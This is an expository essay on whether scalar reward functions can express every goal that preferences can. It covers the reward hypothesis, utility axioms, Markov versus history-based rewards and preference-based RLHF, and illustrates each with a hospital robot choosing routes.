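# Goals that pairwise preferences can express and scalar reward functions cannot

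## Rewards, preferences and what it means to express a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. After each action, it observes the result and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, it learns to act so that its total reward is as large as possible on average. To have the agent do a particular job, someone has to express that job as a rule for assigning rewards. This rule is the reward function, and it is "scalar" when each reward is a single number rather than a list.

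Some goals are hard to turn into numbers. It is not obvious, for instance, how many points a household robot should lose for scuffing a wall. People often find it easier to watch two attempts and pick the better one. This judgement is called a pairwise preference, and engineers have trained many systems on such preferences, including the language models behind chatbots. Engineers usually use the preferences to estimate a reward function. This can work fully only if some reward function expresses the goal behind the preferences, and for some goals none does. Which goals those are depends a good deal on the definitions used.

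### A robot with two routes

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward and then returns. On each leg it can go by the corridor or through the garden. The pharmacy and the ward are the states in which it chooses a route, and "corridor" and "garden" are its actions. The environment consists of the states, the actions and a rule giving the probability of each next state. In this example the next state is always certain, but in a real hospital the lift might break down. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines by its states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function, starting distribution and discount factor.

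A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run. The robot has four possible trajectories: CC (corridor both ways), CG (corridor out, garden back), GC and GG.

Suppose the designer gives 6 points for a corridor leg and 2 for a garden leg, where the path is bumpy. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted by multiplying each reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With γ = ½, the return of CC is 6 + ½ × 6 = 9, while CG comes to 7, GC to 5 and GG to 3. CG and GC differ only because the discount favours taking the corridor first. A policy that involves chance has an expected return, which is the average of the returns weighted by the probability of each trajectory. If the robot tosses a coin to choose its way out and always comes back by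 the corridor, it follows CC and GC half the time each, so its expected return is 7.

These are Markov rewards: each depends only on the latest state and action, or in some versions also on the state the robot has just reached. Suppose the hospital wants the robot to come back by the other route, so that it meets staff on both. The designer could give one point for a return leg that differs from the outward leg. Awarding that point requires a record of the outward leg, because the robot at the ward is in the same state whichever way it came. Such a reward is history-based, meaning that it may depend on the whole trajectory so far.

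Instead of rewarding each step, the designer can also give the whole trajectory one number, called a trajectory score, which here is 1 for CG and GC and 0 for CC and GG. On finite runs without discounting, trajectory scores can express exactly the same goals as history-based rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give a simple construction for this in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, in which the reward after each step is the change in the score. These changes add up to the final score. Computing them generally requires a complete memory of the run.

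*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes two ways to score an agent with several objectives. One scores each step and adds up the scores, and the other scores each complete run and averages over runs. Step-by-step scoring suits cases where a combination of conditions is bad even for a moment, such as moving fast near a patient. Whole-run scoring suits concerns about risk or fairness, and goods that stop adding value once there is enough of them.

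### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, stated the field's working assumption, known as the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected cumulative sum of "a received scalar signal".

The reward hypothesis leaves open whether the reward may depend on history. It also doesn't define a goal independently of reward, and without such a definition we can't check whether a reward expresses the goal correctly. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, and ask which of these preferences a reward can reproduce. Abel and Ho (2026) take a similar approach in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, using an analogy from linguistics. They treat reward as notation and a preference over policies as its meaning, because a reward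 of 7 means nothing on its own. If the hospital multiplies every reward by ten, the robot's best route and the order of any two policies stay the same. In these terms, the reward hypothesis is the claim that every genuine goal can be written as a reward that ranks behaviour the same way.

### From comparisons to a reward

Most preference training still follows the pipeline in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Three processes ran side by side. The agent acted and produced trajectories. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. A neural network learned a reward function from the answers so far, and the agent trained on that reward with an ordinary reinforcement-learning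 algorithm. Contractors answered in three to five seconds on average, and the tasks with real human feedback took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. With about an hour of feedback, the method also taught agents novel behaviours, such as a backflip, that had no obvious reward function.

The link between answers and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each trajectory τ has a score R(τ), in this setting its return, and that the chance of preferring one trajectory to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

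P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)))

With the hospital's returns, a person who compares CC (9) with CG (7) picks CC with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), about 88%. For CC against GG, the difference is 6 and the probability of picking CC is above 99%. Equal scores give 50%. Adding 100 to every score changes none of these probabilities, but doubling every score makes the answers more consistent. Fitting the model means searching for the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however large the difference in scores is.

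The formula requires each trajectory to have a score. The network also requires that score to be a sum of rewards, each of which depends on a short stretch of experience. This was the current observation and action in the robot tasks, and the last four observations in the Atari games. Christiano and colleagues note that a network with memory could make the reward depend on the whole sequence instead. If their pipeline fails on some goal, the cause might therefore be how little experience each reward depends on, rather than the assumption that a score exists.

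Language models are trained by a version of the same process. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the three-stage recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Engineers first train the model on example questions and answers. They then fit a reward model to people's comparisons of responses, and finally use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that score well. Direct Preference Optimization, a method from 2023, omits the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. It solves the same optimisation problem, so it still assumes that responses can be scored. Much of the newer work uses verifiable rewards, which come from checking the answer, as in mathematics, and require no human comparisons.

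Kaufmann and colleagues point to a mismatch between how the reward is fitted and how it is used. Engineers fit it to predict comparisons, then use it to train an agent. A reward that predicts comparisons well may still lead to a poor policy. Lambert adds in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of the same textbook, that at best the fit compresses many dimensions of what people care about into a single number.

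### What a preference compares

The word "preference" covers comparisons between several kinds of thing:

- Trajectories. The ward's staff prefer CC to CG.
- Sets of trajectories. They prefer a week of varied runs to a week in which every run was CC, although they may like CC best as a single run.
- Distributions over trajectories. They prefer a robot that runs CG for certain to one that runs CC or GG with equal chances.
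- Policies. They prefer one rule of behaviour to another, possibly because of what the robot would do in a cellar that it never enters.

Much of the disagreement over which goals rewards can express arises because authors have different items on this list in mind. Policies and distributions are interchangeable for most purposes, but *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) points out an exception. Two policies that differ only in states they never visit produce the same distribution, so only a ranking of policies can place one above the other.

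The gap between trajectories and distributions is wider. People in the training pipeline compare individual trajectories, but the agent needs to know which policy is better, and a policy may produce many different trajectories. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth and Fürnkranz call getting from comparisons of trajectories to comparisons of policies the key step in the problem, and list several ways to do it. If all we know is that the staff rank the trajectories CC, CG, GC, GG, from best to worst, we can't tell whether a robot that always runs CG is better than one that tosses a coin between CC and GG.

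Under one rule, a policy beats its rival only if every run it can produce beats every run the rival can produce, so the two robots are incomparable. Another rule counts wins in random pairings and gives a draw, since CC beats CG and CG beats GG. A third compares average returns, which are 7 for the steady robot and 6 for the gambler. But these averages depend on numbers that the ranking does not determine. If CC were worth 15 and the other values stayed the same, the gambler would average 9 and win. Wirth and Fürnkranz also note that the rule that counts wins can rank three policies in a circle.

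Averaging returns is so familiar in ordinary reinforcement learning that it is easy to overlook as a choice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), for example, takes the return function to represent the designer's preferences between trajectories, and the expected return to represent the designer's preferences between distributions over trajectories. The second assumption is much stronger because it depends on the sizes of the differences between returns as well as their order.

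### Three senses of "express"

In the loosest sense, a reward expresses a goal if it makes the wanted policy optimal, regardless of how it ranks the others. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) extends this to a set of acceptable policies. A reward can express such a set either by making all the acceptable policies tie for the highest expected return, or by giving each of them a higher expected return than every unacceptable policy, in which case their returns may differ.

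In another sense, a reward function expresses a goal if, for any two trajectories, the preferred one has the higher return. The most demanding sense requires that, for any two policies, the preferred one has the higher expected return. Abel and colleagues apply this requirement to deterministic policies, while Subramani and colleagues include randomised ones.

Three Markov rewards for the hospital robot, all with γ = ½, show that the senses differ. Suppose the top row matches what the hospital wants in every respect.

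| Points on the way out (corridor, garden) | Points on the way back (corridor, garden) | CC | CG | GC | GG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 | 6, 2 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 6, 2 | 8, 2 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 3, 2 | 6, 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The bottom row makes CC optimal, as the hospital wants, but puts GC above CG, so it expresses the goal only in the loosest sense. The middle row puts all four trajectories in the right order but not all policies. For example, one robot might always run CG, while another tosses a coin to choose its route out and always returns by the corridor. The hospital is indifferent between them, since both have an expected return of 7 in the top row. In the middle row, the robot that tosses a coin has an expected return of 8 and the other has 7.

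When the environment involves chance, a reward function can rank policies correctly and still misorder trajectories. In the extreme case, only one action is ever available, so there is only one policy. Any reward function then trivially ranks policies correctly, however badly it scores the different trajectories that chance may produce.

Researchers disagree about which sense of expressing a goal matters. Subramani and colleagues favour the ranking of all policies because training often fails to find the best policy, so the order of the others matters too.

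### Expected return is linear

Most arguments about the limits of reward rely on how expected return behaves when policies are mixed. For any two policies A and B, if a policy M makes a single random choice at the start to follow A with probability p or B with probability 1 − p, then M's expected return is the average of the expected returns of A and B, weighted by those probabilities.

The proof takes two lines. Write P_A(τ) for the probability that A produces the trajectory τ, G(τ) for the return of τ, and J for expected return. Since M does whatever A does with probability p and whatever B does otherwise,

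P_M(τ) = p P_A(τ) + (1 − p) P_B(τ) for every τ.

Multiply both sides by G(τ) and add up over all trajectories:

J(M) = p J(A) + (1 − p) J(B).

If A always runs CC (9) and B always runs GG (3), choosing between them with a fair coin gives an average of ½ × 9 + ½ × 3 = 6. A coin that picks A a quarter of the time gives 4.5. The proof requires only that G gives each trajectory one number, not that G is a sum of rewards, so it also holds for history-based rewards and any trajectory score.

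The robot has to toss the coin once, before the run starts. If it tosses a coin at the pharmacy and again at the ward, it produces all four trajectories equally often. In this small example, the average under the hospital's Markov reward stays the same, because (9 + 7 + 5 + 3) / 4 is also 6. But the average score for coming back by the other route changes, because the robot with one toss runs CC or GG and scores 0, while the robot with two tosses averages ½.

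A mixture of A and B can therefore never score higher than the better of the two. If A and B tie, every mixture of them ties as well, so expected return gives no reason to prefer or avoid variety. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this in image generators and robots. When several trajectories earn the same top reward, a model that always produces one of them is as optimal as a model that spreads over all of them.

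Mixing two policies with the same third policy also preserves their order. If A scores 9, B scores 7 and C scores 3, then an equal mixture of A and C scores 6 and an equal mixture of B and C scores 5, so A's mixture still ranks higher, by half the original margin. This property, called independence, is one of the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which together guarantee that a preference between distributions can be represented by a score that averages in this way.

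### Forms of goal, from narrow to general

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways to specify a goal and determined, for each of the 289 ordered pairs, whether one can express every ranking of policies that the other can. They found that many of the practical ones are incomparable, meaning that each can express something the others cannot. Four of the 17, however, can be ordered so that each expresses everything the one before it can.

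Every Markov reward gives each trajectory a score, its return. The reverse fails for "either but not both" goals, such as coming back by the other route, and Abel and colleagues prove that some goals of this kind have no Markov reward. Every trajectory score gives a complete and transitive ranking of distributions over trajectories, by their average score. The reverse fails here too, because the average score is linear in the distribution. Subramani and colleagues give the example of wanting a particular trajectory to occur at least half the time, with no preference about how often it occurs beyond that. Suppose A always produces this trajectory and B never does. An equal mixture of A and B meets the threshold, so it is exactly as good as A and better than B, but any trajectory score would put it halfway between them.

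The 17 forms of objective that Subramani and colleagues compare all rank policies completely and transitively. Their comparison therefore excludes arbitrary pairwise relations, which may contain cycles or leave some pairs unranked. Standard planning and learning algorithms work with Markov rewards, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive of the 17 forms are intractable to optimise in general.

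| Form of goal | What the designer supplies | How two policies compare | A hospital goal that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | A number for each state and action | By the expected discounted sum | Take the corridor rather than the garden on each leg |
| Trajectory score (or history-based reward) | A number for each whole run | By the average score | Come back by the other route |
| Complete and transitive ranking of distributions | An order, with ties, of all distributions over runs | By their places in the order | Run CC at least half the time, with no credit for more |
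| Arbitrary pairwise relation | A verdict for each pair, or none | By the verdict on that pair alone | Prefer the robot that wins more paired comparisons, even if the wins form a circle |

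## The case that a scalar reward can express any rational goal

Michael Littman, another reinforcement-learning researcher, suggested the reward hypothesis to Sutton. Much of the support for it comes from practice, where engineers have found workable rewards for very different tasks. A chess program gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. A robot in a maze loses a point for each step until it escapes, so it learns to escape quickly. In both cases the designer uses the reward to specify the goal, and the agent works out how to achieve it.

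*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) extends the list to goals that look harder to reduce to one number. A designer can combine several objectives by weighting each one, trade present benefits against later ones, and favour or avoid risk. To avoid risk, for example, a hospital could score a robot's run by the square root of the number of doses it delivers. Four doses for certain then score 2, while an even chance of nine doses or none scores only 1.5 on average, even though it delivers an average of 4.5 doses. A person can also supply the reward, through a thumbs-up or a questionnaire, which covers goals of the kind "I'll know it when I see it".

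The main thesis of Silver and colleagues is different. They argue that maximising reward in a rich environment would be enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that discovered new opening sequences in Go from a reward for winning. The example shows how much behaviour can come from one simple goal, but winning at Go was already easy to write as a reward. They distinguish their thesis from the reward hypothesis, and neither implies the other.

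Examples cannot show that every goal has a reward, so Bowling and colleagues look for a proof. They define a goal as a preference between distributions over histories, then work out what conditions the preference must meet for a reward to reproduce it. A history can be any finite sequence of observations and actions, and the environment only limits which ones the agent can bring about.

### The four axioms

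Most of these conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern, who studied choices between lotteries. A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, A ≻ B means that A is strictly better, and A ~ B means that they are equally good. The mixture pA + (1 − p)C is a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. A drinks machine can illustrate all four axioms.

- Completeness. For any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. A customer may prefer coffee to tea, prefer tea to coffee or like them equally, but may not find them impossible to compare.
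- Transitivity. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A customer who likes coffee at least as much as tea, and tea at least as much as water, likes coffee at least as much as water.
- Independence. For any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Suppose the machine is faulty and gives water three times in ten, whichever button the customer presses. A customer who prefers coffee to tea should still press the coffee button.
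- Continuity. If A ≽ B ≽ C, then some p between 0 and 1 makes pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Suppose a customer ranks coffee first, tea second and water last. If the coffee button rarely fails, it is better than a certain cup of tea, and if it nearly always fails, it is worse. At some failure rate in between, the two are equally good.

Completeness is more demanding than it looks, because it rules out being unable to compare two options, though it allows liking them equally. If the customer likes tea and coffee equally, a free biscuit with the tea should make them prefer the tea. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possibly incomparable values, and there a small improvement to one side may not create a preference. They note that the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of the theory without completeness in 1962. They find transitivity straightforward because they think no coherent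 goal contains a cycle, though defenders of cyclic preferences disagree.

### From the axioms to a score

The expected utility theorem states that a preference satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number usually called its utility, such that A ≽ B exactly when the average of u under A is at least its average under B. When the outcomes are whole trajectories, the utility is a trajectory score.

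The drinks machine example shows where the numbers come from. Coffee, the best drink, scores 1, and water, the worst, scores 0. By continuity, there is some gamble between coffee and water that the customer finds exactly as good as getting tea for certain. If that gamble gives a 70% chance of coffee, tea scores 0.7.

If a machine gives tea half the time and water half the time, then by independence we can replace the tea with the equally good lottery without changing how the customer ranks the machine. The machine then gives coffee 35% of the time and water otherwise, and its average score is also 0.35, the average of 0.7 and 0. We can reduce any lottery over the three drinks to a chance of coffee in the same way. A higher chance of coffee is always better, again by independence, so the average score ranks all the lotteries correctly.

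The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, because multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged. The theorem also shows that no other changes preserve this ranking. The ratios between differences in score are therefore fixed. For this customer, the step from water to tea is always 7/3 times the step from tea to coffee. These ratios describe how the customer chooses between gambles, and they need not measure how much the customer enjoys each drink.

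*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) lists the separation of reward specification from the mechanics of the environment as one of the practical advantages of this approach. A designer can say which outcomes are better without knowing how likely each one is.

### Why accept independence

People have doubted independence more than any other axiom. According to Bowling and colleagues, it made early readers sceptical of von Neumann and Morgenstern's results. The usual defence is that the shared part of two lotteries cannot affect which is better. If the faulty machine gives water, the customer's choice of button makes no difference. If it works, the customer gets the drink they chose. For someone who prefers coffee, pressing "coffee" therefore never turns out worse than pressing "tea".

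Goals that violate independence can also lead to strange choices. Suppose the hospital scores a policy by the average number of doses delivered minus three times the variance. One dose for certain scores 1 and no dose scores 0, so the hospital prefers the dose. If each option is then mixed equally with no dose, the first becomes an even chance of one dose, which has an average of ½ and a variance of ¼ and so scores −¼. The second is still no dose and scores 0. The hospital would now rather deliver nothing than have an even chance of delivering a dose. The square-root score from earlier also avoids risk, but it never reverses a preference this way, because it gives each outcome a number and then averages those numbers.

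Bowling and colleagues add a defence aimed at agents that act over time. They propose an axiom called sequential consistency:

h·A ≻ h·B if and only if C[h → A] ≻ C[h → B]

h is a possible beginning of a run, and h·A is that beginning followed by A. C[h → A] is an uncertain plan C, changed so that A follows whenever the run begins with h. The axiom requires the best way to continue after h to be the same whether h is still a possibility or has already happened.

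The hospital's threshold goal, that the robot should go by the corridor both ways (CC) on at least half of its runs, breaks this axiom. Suppose the robot picks its outward route at random and takes the corridor a quarter of the time. Before the run, the hospital doesn't care how the robot would return after going out by the corridor, because CC can happen on at most a quarter of runs. Once the robot has gone out by the corridor, the hospital prefers that it return the same way, because that makes CC certain. The hospital's preference has changed only because the outward route is now settled.

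People make similar reversals with money. Someone may prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but on day 100 take the $100 rather than wait another day for the $110. Bowling and colleagues think sequential consistency is much harder to reject than independence.

This defence has two limits. Independence implies sequential consistency, but sequential consistency requires independence only between options that share a beginning, so someone can accept it and still reject independence for other options. Also, if the hospital's goal is about how often CC occurs under a policy, the hospital has no reason to reconsider when one run begins by the corridor, because that doesn't change the frequency. The defence is therefore strongest for goals about how one run turns out.

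Another objection is that real people violate the axioms, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in many experiments. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person can have a consistent goal and still choose badly. This defends the claim about goals, but it is less help to an engineer who must infer the goal from people's choices alone.

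### From a score to a reward

The theorem provides a score for each history, and paying the agent the change in the score turns it into a reward for each step. If h is the history so far and t is the next transition, meaning one observation and one action, the reward that Bowling and colleagues define is

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

Suppose the hospital robot has a third step, parking at its charger. The hospital gives 2 points for delivering the medicine, 1 for returning, 2 more for returning by the other route, and 1 for parking. A run that goes out by the corridor and back through the garden then earns these rewards:

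| History so far | Score u | Reward for the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | – |
| Corridor out | 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Corridor out, garden back | 5 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Corridor out, garden back, park | 6 | 6 − 5 = 1 |

The rewards add up to 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, the score of the whole run. This always works, because each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

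[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + [u(h₃) − u(h₂)] = u(h₃) − u(h₀)

With the empty history's score set to 0, each run's total reward therefore equals its score, and each policy's expected total reward equals its expected score. So the reward ranks policies exactly as the preference does.

The four axioms thus imply the reward hypothesis, provided that rewards may depend on history. They must in the example, because the same return leg would have earned 1 point instead of 3 if the robot had gone out through the garden.

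Some tasks never end, so there is no final score to compare. Bowling and colleagues rank one policy above another if its histories are at least as good in every run beyond some length. Suppose one policy starts at −100 points and gains 2 points a step, while another starts at 0 and gains 1. The first is ahead in every run longer than 100 steps, so it ranks higher. If two policies kept overtaking each other forever, this rule would rank neither above the other, even though the preference between histories is complete.

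### A fifth axiom for Markov rewards

A Markov reward doesn't require remembering the whole history. Such a reward exists only if the preference satisfies a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference.

The axiom concerns what happens when the same transition t comes before two different futures, A and B. It allows t to shrink the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. In terms of scores,

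u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

An axiom about preferences can't mention scores, so it has to state the same thing as a comparison between lotteries. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A). Dividing by 1 + γ(t) turns the coefficients into probabilities that add up to 1, and the result is the axiom itself:

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

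When γ(t) = 1, each lottery is a fair coin toss between two futures, with t placed before one of them. The axiom then requires indifference about which future t delays.

The two-leg hospital robot, with 6 points for a corridor leg, 2 for a garden leg and γ = ½, passes this test. Let t be the corridor on the way out, A the corridor on the way back and B the garden on the way back. A and B score 6 and 2 by themselves, and 9 and 7 after t, so t halves the difference from 4 to 2. The left-hand lottery averages ⅔ × 9 + ⅓ × 2 = 6⅔, and the right-hand one averages ⅔ × 7 + ⅓ × 6 = 6⅔. A preference for returning by the other route fails the test, because the better return leg then depends on the outward leg, and no γ(t) from 0 to 1 can reverse the order of two return legs.

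The Markov reward theorem states that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t), both depending only on the transition, such that the average of u ranks all distributions correctly and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with u = 0 for the empty history.

The proof is short. The first four axioms give a score u, which we can shift so that the empty history scores 0. Let r(t) be the score of t alone. If we take A to be the history h and B to be the empty history, the difference equation becomes u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which is the equation we wanted. Conversely, suppose this equation holds for every history. Averaging extends it to distributions, and subtracting the equation for t·B from the one for t·A cancels r(t) and leaves the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks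 each step of a proof, so any dispute has to be about the axioms or the definition of a goal.

Applying the equation three times gives a three-step history a score of r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). If γ is the same number below 1 for every transition, this is the ordinary discounted return. If γ is always 1, it is a plain sum. A transition with γ = 0 ends an episode, because nothing after it counts. The preference determines γ and fixes r up to a change of scale, so the designer doesn't have to choose among these forms. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom for work that needs one constant discount.

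Bowling and colleagues also give a procedure for building the reward from comparisons alone. It sorts the single transitions, each transition taken twice in a row, and the empty history. It then finds their scores u by searching for break-even lotteries, as with the cup of tea, and computes γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. For the corridor on the way out, γ is 9/6 − 1 = ½. The number of sorting steps grows only slightly faster than the number of transitions.

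Under this procedure, however, the hospital must judge a history in which the robot leaves the pharmacy twice without returning in between. This can't happen, but completeness covers impossible histories too.

### Two earlier sets of axioms

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already argued against requiring preferences about impossible sequences. A chess program doesn't need to evaluate a game in which it makes the same pawn move over and over. Without that requirement, Pitis found no reason to keep every discount factor at or below 1. Picking up a donor organ, for example, might double the importance of any later delay. Pitis required only that the discount factors eventually shrink the weight of the distant future.

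Pitis also defines preferences differently, as comparisons between "prospects", each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Pitis chose prospects because a trajectory doesn't show what might have happened. If a robot rushes past a patient and narrowly misses, it is unclear whether to judge the trajectory by its harmless outcome or by the risk. Prospects include the risk, but Pitis admits that there is no obvious way to ask people for preferences between them.

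Pitis adds three axioms to four of the von Neumann–Morgenstern type. The first is that differences between policies don't matter if they never affect behaviour. The second is that what happens in the very distant future makes a vanishing difference. The third, dynamic consistency, is that the agent ranks two plans the same way just before an action as just after it, before learning where the action has led. The reward follows from this third axiom. The scores given to plans before and after the action rank them the same way, so one set of scores must be a shifted and rescaled copy of the other. The shift is the reward for the action, and the scale factor is its discount.

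A reward with a single fixed discount cannot express every preference that meets these axioms. Pitis imagines an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths and can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low, middle or high path is worth 100, 0 or 50 respectively. With certain values for the routes that involve jumping, the full set of values still seems rational, but no reward with a constant discount below 1 fits them all. At γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the other routes give two of the three paths values of −30 and −20, which reverses their order.

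A fixed discount can still get the best policy right. For any preference that satisfies the seven axioms and has an optimal policy, and for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, Pitis proves that exactly one reward reproduces the optimal policy and its values:

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ E[U*(s′)]

U* is the score from acting optimally, U*(s, a) is the score from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally, and s′ is the next state. An ordinary Markov reward can therefore express all these preferences in the loosest sense of "express". But the formula requires U*, so the designer would have to solve the problem before writing the reward. The reward may also rank suboptimal policies wrongly.

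*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) returns to preferences about what happens in a run. Its key axiom is that preferences are memoryless, meaning that A ≽ B exactly when t·A ≽ t·B, where t·A is the transition t followed by A. This axiom yields a reward for each transition and a discount that multiplies everything that follows. A stronger axiom, additivity, yields the plain sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that their own fifth axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if the discount may be any positive number, and to additivity if the discount is always 1. Their axiom also allows a discount of 0, which makes all futures equally good after a transition that ends the episode. Strict memorylessness rules this out if the futures weren't equally good before the transition was added.

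### Reward as notation

Many rewards can represent the same preference, which fits Abel and Ho's view that a reward is only notation for a preference. On this view, the objection that a number is too crude to be a goal is mistaken, because the number isn't meant to have meaning on its own. Abel also coauthored the Markov reward theorem.

A reward function can change without changing which behaviour is optimal. Suppose a designer gives the robot 5 extra points for entering the ward, to help it learn. The robot may then step in and out all day. If it also loses 5 points on leaving, each visit adds nothing to the total, and the optimal behaviour stays the same. Abel and Ho cite a classic result from 1999 that, in general, a bonus may change the optimal behaviour unless it is a difference between values attached to states.

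Abel and Ho suspect that any account of goals connected with experience can be expressed as a preference relation, but they don't claim that a Markov reward can express every such relation. Their table of existing ways to represent goals includes several that are more expressive than Markov rewards, such as constraints, strict priorities and sensitivity to risk. They suggest that the field settled on its usual assumptions partly because these make values easy to compute. That is a good reason to use Markov rewards where they fit, but it doesn't show that a rational goal must satisfy the fifth axiom.

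### What the view concedes

Bowling and colleagues' theorem gives the conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds, but it doesn't show that every goal meets them. They present the result as neither a simple affirmation nor a refutation of the hypothesis.

Failing the fifth axiom is the less serious problem, because what counts as the latest transition depends on who is observing. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to see more than the agent does and to calculate the reward from what the designer sees. If every entry in the hospital's log includes the outward route, a reward for returning by the other route can depend on the latest entry alone.

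A better record can't repair a failure of independence or continuity, since those axioms already apply to complete histories. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward while keeping another above a limit can violate both axioms. They are more optimistic about penalties for variance. In their example, the agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 itself, and a large enough penalty makes it best to choose the opposite of what it received. They attribute the difficulty to the fifth axiom and add memory, which does allow a reward to make that policy optimal. But a variance penalty can also violate independence, as in the hospital dosing example, and then no trajectory score can reproduce its ranking of all policies.

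Defenders of the hypothesis can respond that such preferences are irrational and therefore don't count as goals. But if "rational" means obeying the axioms, the claim that a scalar reward can express any rational goal is true by definition. To apply the claim to the goals people want machines to pursue, defenders have to argue for each axiom separately. The best argument for independence applies mainly to goals about a single run. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the reward hypothesis among the field's implicit assumptions that researchers should relax.

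## The case that step-by-step rewards miss goals about a whole trajectory

Take a very small environment with one state, two actions called a and b, and runs of two steps. The goal is to repeat the first action, so aa and bb are good runs, and ab and ba are bad ones. As there is only one state, a Markov reward gives the designer just two numbers to choose, r(a) and r(b). With discount γ, the four returns are

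G(aa) = r(a) + γ r(a)

G(bb) = r(b) + γ r(b)

G(ab) = r(a) + γ r(b)

G(ba) = r(b) + γ r(a)

The first two add up to (1 + γ)(r(a) + r(b)), and so do the last two. Therefore

G(aa) + G(bb) = G(ab) + G(ba).

If aa and bb both had higher returns than ab and ba, the returns of aa and bb would add up to more than those of ab and ba. But the two sums are always equal, so no choice of r(a) and r(b) ranks the runs correctly.

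Giving an action different rewards on the first and second steps doesn't help. Both sides of the equation would still contain the same four terms, the first-step rewards for a and b and their discounted second-step rewards. Because the rewards score each action separately, they can't capture whether the two actions match.

A Markov reward can express this goal in the loosest sense of "express". If the designer gives a reward of 1 for a and 0 for b, the agent will choose aa, which is a good run. But the reward fails if someone else chooses the first action. If a visitor presses one of two buttons and the agent has to press the same one, the agent will press a even after the visitor has pressed b. The reward also misleads an agent that hasn't finished learning, because it gives the bad run ab a higher return than the good run bb.

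### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues separate the task a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it to the agent. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. A partial ordering may leave some pairs unranked. These can express more than the usual idea of a task as a place to reach. In a grid with a goal square and a fire, "reach the goal quickly" leaves open whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still forever. An ordering of trajectories can also express a task such as reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else reaching a nearer subgoal in under twenty.

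Their main counterexample has two states with the same two actions in each, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose different actions in the two states. They compare it to XOR, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The hospital that wants its robot to come back by the other route has a goal of the same form. With a Markov reward, whether an action is optimal in one state doesn't depend on which optimal action the agent takes in the other. If "corridor out, garden back" and "garden out, corridor back" are both optimal, then both routes are optimal on each leg, so going the same way twice is optimal too. Abel and colleagues show that no choice of discount or transition probabilities avoids this.

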